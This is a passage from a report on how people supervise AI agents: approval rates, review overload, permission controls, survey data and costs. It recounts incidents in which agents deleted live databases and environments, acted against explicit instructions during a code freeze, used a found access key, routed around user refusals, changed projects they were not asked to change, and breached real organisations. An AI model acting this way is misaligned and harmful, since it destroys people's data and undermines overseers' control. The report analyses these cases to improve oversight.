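People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

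Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but some of the change may reflect who keeps using the agent, since people who distrust it are unlikely to use it 750 times. The product also started in manual mode at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted.

The reasons for interrupting are less reassuring than the rate. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user had already got enough help. Some of these corrections may have prevented damage, but the list has no separate category for stopping a dangerous action, so we can't tell how often these users caught one.

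Watching an agent also becomes harder when it works for longer, and a user who turns on automatic approval and leaves isn't supervising it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

The agent itself can ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and it more often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, so an organisation shouldn't treat these questions as a substitute for required approvals.

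The same research covers agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified 998,481 of their actions and judged that 73% had a human involved in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. A human seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, which are harder to check.

These are rough estimates. When Anthropic checked some of the classifications by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. But some customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't observe.

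Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a human to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit if regulators agreed. Its evidence also comes mainly from programming, which it admits is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review code before releasing it. Monitoring an agent works less well for refunds, because a payment may have gone through before anyone can stop it.

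Anthropic's *enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from the company's data. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. This is some evidence that users stay involved, but none of the groups has yet published a check of the approval or interruption rates.

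### When reviewers get more work

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can review before merging it into the product. Agents let programmers produce pull requests much faster, so software companies are among the first to show what happens when there is more work than reviewers can check.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice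 as much to check.

Humans reviewed 89% of changes at first and 68% at the end. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to a company that starts with 1,000 changes and ends with 3,100.

| Human review | Of 1,000 changes before | Of 3,100 changes after |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
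| None | 110 | 990 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but nine times as many changes had no human review. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before.

Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read it carefully. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss undiscovered security holes and code that works today but is hard to maintain.

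The company filled much of the gap with AI reviewers, which went from checking about 19% of changes to about 84%. Late in the period, it also began approving some changes automatically. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code people no longer check. A retailer could do the same by listing the refunds that employees don't see.

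These figures come from one company with generous AI budgets and an unusually strong push to use AI, so they may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers merged changes at 224 organisations. Reviewers checked AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the analysis weights the changes by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific contributors more than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

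Studies also disagree about whether AI-written changes take longer to approve. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, and found that AI-authored ones took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' changes merged faster on average than people's, possibly because they were narrower in scope. Since a simple average doesn't show whether the tasks were easier or the reviewers quicker, the adjusted comparison is better evidence about workload, at least at the company He et al. studied.

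AI reviewers don't necessarily remove the work of reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but 89% also checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. The interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to check, but the results don't show that AI review solves this problem.

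### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals required second checks long before software companies used agents. In the simulations described earlier, nurses omitted most steps of a double check, and nurses' reports from real wards help explain why.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, includes focus groups in which nurses said they knowingly departed from the procedure because it was impractical. They admitted deliberately not checking the patient's identity, including in paediatric intensive care. Some used an informal alternative, such as asking the patient or a parent. A form with two signatures might not show any of these departures.

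When the hospital pharmacy prepared injections in advance, nurses needed less time for double-checking and may have been more likely to do it as a result. The retailer could similarly save its second reviewer time by having software fetch the order and refund history directly from the payment records.

Ward records give some support for second checks. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found omitted doses in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions and reported that double-checking reduced the risk of an omission by 30%. But staff may have chosen which prescriptions to double-check, so those prescriptions could already have differed from the rest. A record of a second check also doesn't show whether the second person worked independently.

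### Few figures on scheduled reviews

Companies that recertify employees' access should have similar records, because the software can log every decision. But there seem to be no independent public data on what share of permissions managers revoke or how long they spend reviewing each one. The warnings about certification fatigue described earlier came mostly from vendors and commentators and included no measurements of either.

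A company can examine its own logs, but the share of permissions that managers revoke is as ambiguous as the 97% approval rate. If they revoke 2%, either the access was already in good order or nobody looked. Review time is more revealing, though only very short times are strong evidence. A manager who confirms 200 permissions in four minutes has spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which isn't long enough to read most of them. A manager who takes two hours may have read them all or spent part of the time on something else.

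The company could also check whether managers revoke permissions it knows are obsolete, such as access to a project that has closed. It could then use the share they revoke as the catch rate in the exposure formula, without planting anything.

### What users can change or withdraw

Reviewers can act on what they find only if the product lets them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, most from academic papers. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Another two systems learned from users' decisions but gave users no way to prevent or reverse that learning.

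They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026:

| Agent | How users control its actions | What they can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | They can block a tool, but can't turn off the automated approvals that sometimes occur under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Approve access, for example to a folder | New sessions start without it, but old sessions keep it and users can't withdraw it in the app |
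| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve each action that a permission covers | They can't approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | Nothing, for actions in that browser |
| Codex | Approve actions, or turn on automated review | They can turn automated review off at any time, but not for one tool alone |

The chatbot's "Needs approval" setting is the most troubling for anyone who relies on approval records. In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. An auditor who saw only the setting would assume a person had agreed. The retailer should record who or what approved each action and which setting was on.

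Claude Cowork shows why revocation needs testing too. An agent could have no access to a folder in a new session but still have it when someone reopened an old one, so a manager who checked only a new session could wrongly conclude that the permission had ended. Michael and Roesner found no permanent way to withdraw the access except by uninstalling the app or, where possible, through the computer's operating system.

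They tested the products as ordinary users and couldn't inspect the software, which the companies may have changed since. An organisation may also have administrative controls that these users didn't. But the commercial agents generally gave people more ways to change permissions over time than the academic proposals, which mostly focused on setting and enforcing them.

### What practitioners say they do

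Logs record what people approved but not what they were thinking. For their October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. People could choose more than one answer. Many adjust their attention to the risk, with 76.6% looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. A third said they had become less careful over time.

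One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work described letting the agent generate it without reading anything. Another said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may therefore reflect tiredness or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. At the retailer, a program that learned from employees' approvals might treat those from a hurried December as evidence that they were happy to pay every claim.

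Among survey respondents, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative control of a machine. A company could list such permissions as prohibited in a manifest, so that nobody has to decide about them in a hurry.

Refusing one action may not be enough. One interviewee said that after several refusals the agent stopped asking but carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected those refusals. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If an employee refuses a $180 refund, the retailer needs to decide whether the agent may offer $180 in store credit instead.

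Agents can also use permissions they legitimately hold to do more than they were asked. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. A second reviewer who checked only whether the access was authorised would have found nothing wrong.

These are people's accounts of their own behaviour, which may be too favourable. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

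Because the survey is about individuals, it also can't show how many organisations keep a register of their agents, name an owner for each one or have tested that they can stop it. A useful survey of organisations would collect evidence, such as the date of the last test, because a manager who has never tried to stop an agent may sincerely believe it would be easy.

### What oversight costs

Human review can easily cost more than the agent. In an invented example, the refund agent's model costs 20 cents per claim, or $60 a day for 300 claims. If an employee spends two minutes approving each refund, the ten hours of work at $25 an hour add $250, or 81% of the daily running cost. If employees check only 60 claims at the same pace, review costs $50, or 45% of the lower total. A better rule about which claims need a person may therefore save much more than a cheaper model.

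At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per code change rose more than tenfold. These figures understate what the additional changes cost because they exclude the time engineers spent writing and reviewing code.

Removing approvals can save time, but how much is uncertain. Anthropic reports that business customers who let software approve Claude Code's actions complete about 25% more pull requests. But these customers chose that mode, and the most productive programmers may have been the most eager to try it. The extra pull requests also need reviewers, so some of the time one programmer saves may become work for a colleague.

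## Incidents in which approval or review was at issue

Public incidents give some idea of the damage that reviewing agents might prevent. The best-documented ones happened at Amazon, which sells coding agents and has its own engineers use them. But Amazon and the press disagree about what happened and which rules changed afterwards.

### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost access to Cost Explorer, a service that shows their spending. The Financial Times reported in February that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The engineers had only wanted to fix a minor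 bug, according to the Japanese @IT article *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was a user's error in setting access controls, not AI. The two accounts compare as follows.

| | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent could do | Anything the engineer could do | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
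| Who approved its actions | Engineers let agents work "without intervention" | Users choose what Kiro may do, and by default it asks before acting |
| Second reviewer | Not needed in this case, though AWS normally requires one | None mentioned before the outage |
| Damage | 13 hours without the service | One service in one Chinese region, and no customer inquiries |
| Change afterwards | Peer review and staff training | "Mandatory peer review for production access", among other safeguards |

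Neither account identifies who stopped Kiro or who restored the service.

Despite the tone of Amazon's reply, both accounts agree that an agent used permissions that were too broad and that AWS later required a colleague's review. The new safeguards can be consistent with the claim of user error, although The Decoder sees a tension between them. A company can blame a badly configured role and still conclude that a second person should have checked it.

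Amazon also argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same outage. An engineer with that role would have had permission to delete the environment too, but the argument is less convincing about the decision to delete it, since few engineers would delete a live system to fix a minor bug.

It isn't clear whether Kiro requested approval before deleting the environment. If it did and an engineer agreed, a per-action approval failed, and a better approval screen might have helped. If an engineer had turned off the requests, the fault was a standing approval that covered far too much. Amazon's remedy fits the second case better, because it requires a colleague to review an engineer's access to production, the live systems that customers use. The colleague will catch an overly broad role only by checking what the role allows.

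If Kiro inherited the engineer's access, an ordinary permissions review could easily have missed the problem, as it could with a refund agent that used its manager's login.

Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about an outage involving another of the company's coding assistants, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

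### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in early March. During one, shoppers couldn't check out, see their account details or look up prices for about six hours.

Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, asked engineers to attend a meeting about the outages. The briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The reference to AI was removed before the meeting, according to Roytburg's (2026) *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, which draws on the newspaper's reporting.

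Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

If Amazon's account is right, reviewing the tool's permissions would not have prevented the incident, because a person carried out the change. A second reviewer would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date or checked the live system. A reviewer who looked up the same page would probably have agreed with the advice. IMDA's suggestion that approvers learn to spot references to outdated policies would apply here, though an old wiki page can look just like a current one.

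Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. A technical limit on how much of the website one change could affect would have reduced the damage even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

### Which of Amazon's new rules are real

The most widely repeated rule, that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer's sign-off for any AI-assisted change, is also the most doubtful. According to the Financial Times, Treadwell stated it in the briefing note. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and other outlets reported that engineers "now" need this sign-off, but the Financial Times's sentence doesn't include "now" and could describe an existing practice. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers don't need such a sign-off, and in its own statement it called reports of new approval requirements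 for engineers using AI tools "false".

Both accounts could be accurate if Treadwell described a plan that Amazon then dropped, but no public source confirms this. The briefing note is good evidence that a senior executive wrote about such a rule, but weaker evidence that anyone enforced it.

NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, reported a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems whose failure would directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, which concerned new requirements for engineers working with AI tools rather than a rule for everyone who changes those systems.

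| Reported rule | What it covers | Amazon's position | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Access to live systems at AWS | Confirmed | Announced without an end date |
| Senior sign-off | AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level retail engineers | Denied | May never have taken effect |
| Two reviews and a written record | Changes to 335 critical retail systems | Not clearly covered by its denial | 90 days, with no public word on what followed |

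If the reset began in March, it would have ended in June. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November that Amazon had revised its guidelines for engineers' roles to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use. That revision might make engineers less eager to accept an agent's changes, but it doesn't show whether those changes still need two reviews.

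Amazon may also have struggled to find enough reviewers. It cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Engineers told the Financial Times that they faced more urgent incidents each day as a result, though Amazon disputes the link. An employee quoted in PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* called the daily workload "untenable".

Senior sign-off would have added to the review workload. If a senior engineer has eight junior colleagues who each make three AI-assisted changes a day, reviewing those changes at 20 minutes each takes eight hours, her whole working day. Requiring two reviews on a fixed list of critical systems seems more sensible, because the requirement depends on how much damage a change could do, and nobody has to decide which changes count as AI-assisted.

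### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building a product with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He told the agent eleven times not to change anything. According to @IT, the agent still wiped the live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. It chose to recreate the tables as the cleanest fix and destroyed more than 1,200 records.

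A manifest review would probably have exposed this risk if the manifest had listed what the agent's login could do. It would have shown that the login could change the live database, which the freeze prohibited. A reviewer who asked what enforced the freeze would have found only Lemkin's written instructions. The World Economic Forum's profile requires a technical control for every such limit, and a read-only database login would have provided one.

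The PocketOS case is less clear-cut. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported on 29 April that an agent in Cursor, a coding program, had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as PocketOS, a start-up. According to Smith, the agent found an access key in the company's code during a routine task, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups.

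These second-hand accounts differ on details. Smith describes an AWS key, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an April case, evidently the same one, in which the agent deleted storage at Railway, a different hosting company. Mallett also wrongly says Anthropic operates Cursor. There is good evidence for the deletion but not for where the key came from.

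On Smith's account, a manifest review could easily have missed the excess access. The manifest might have truthfully listed "read code" and "edit code", with no mention of the database. A reviewer would have had to ask what the agent could reach with any passwords or keys it came across. A review of the key itself would have been more useful, because it would have led the reviewer to ask why the key was in the code and why one key could delete both the data and the backups.

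The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and stop it. In РИАМО's Russian news report *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Sergey Zhitinsky, founder of the company Git in Sky, recommends that an agent gather data and prepare a plan, a person approve the plan, and a separate program carry it out. This separation of duties would have protected PocketOS only if the agent had no other route to the database, such as a forgotten key.

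### Later deletions

In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The backups restored only part of the data. A reviewer might reasonably have let the agent delete test data, but the same agent could also delete the live data. Separate logins for the two databases would therefore have been a better safeguard than another approval.

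In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. Its sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server shortly before. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says that TV4, the broadcaster, blamed human factors and a failed backup, though its programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement. TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

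TV4's explanation resembles Amazon's. Whether the error is attributed to an agent or an employee matters little for a review of permissions, because somebody should have questioned any access that let either one delete the only usable copy of a season.

Detecting an agent's mistake has sometimes depended on the agent reporting it. William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in some lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, he found a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a set of notes. Tom's Hardware reports that he recovered the files from Dropbox. Organisations can't rely on such messages, because an agent can't report a mistake it doesn't recognise.

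### Breaches by the laboratories' own agents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Whoever approved the evaluations presumably did not intend the agents to reach real companies. If so, the evaluations that ran differed from the ones that were approved, and a second reviewer of the plan would not have caught the error. Catching it would have required someone to check the running setup before the agents started.

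In a post at the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber-security evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These decisions don't by themselves establish who must approve the next evaluation.

Digital Trends has reported "another" Australian government data breach caused by an OpenAI agent. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. This is a condition for restarting, but OpenAI itself decides when it has met it. The refund agent would be in a similar position if the customer-service manager alone could decide that a fault was fixed.

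A voluntary agreement later that month could involve more outsiders in oversight. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press says it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but not Amazon.

An auditor might notice that a company lets the same team run an evaluation and approve its restart, and a board committee could then ask executives to change that. But both would normally act after the fact, and neither is well placed to approve individual agents' access day to day. The term "internal controls" could include a second reviewer for dangerous permissions, or it could mean much less. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so its effect will depend on what each company writes into its own rules.

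### Why incidents can't show how often review works

The security company Cyera reviewed 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026. According to РИАМО, 344 of them concerned companies, and 137 of those involved actual damage, including 65 cases of deleted data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* attributes 188 cases to agents that did harm without an attacker. The agents almost always had access to a command line or a code repository, and did not ask for confirmation before a dangerous command.

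Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The estimate assumes the person would have refused. At the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's test with planted commands, confirmation would have stopped about 47 of the 344. @IT cites the same test to argue that adding approvals won't prevent such accidents, and notes that Anthropic's software blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

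The true figure could be well above 47. Cyera proposes asking people only about irreversible actions, and they might pay more attention than Anthropic's testers, who had many routine requests to approve. The incidents can't show whether they would, because in most of them no person was asked anything. Cyera sells security products for AI agents, which gives it a reason to present the cases as preventable.

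A larger collection of incidents still wouldn't show how well review works. Suppose reviewers at one company see 10,000 dangerous requests a year and stop 99% of them, while reviewers at another see 200 and stop half. Both companies would have 100 incidents, so counting incidents would make their reviewers look equally effective. Successful refusals usually leave no public trace, so the collection would consist of cases in which review failed, came too late or didn't exist.

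The cases that become public overrepresent failures that are easy to notice, such as an emptied database. An agent that reads customer records it doesn't need may go unnoticed for years. This may partly explain why deletions account for almost half of Cyera's damaging cases.

Judging a rule by what happens after an incident is just as hard. Amazon introduced its reset after an exceptionally bad run of outages, so the following months would probably have been better even without the new rule. The company could have learned more by first requiring two reviews on only half of the 335 systems and comparing them with the rest. It would have needed to count the changes reviewers rejected as well as the outages, because 90 days might bring too few serious outages to show a difference.
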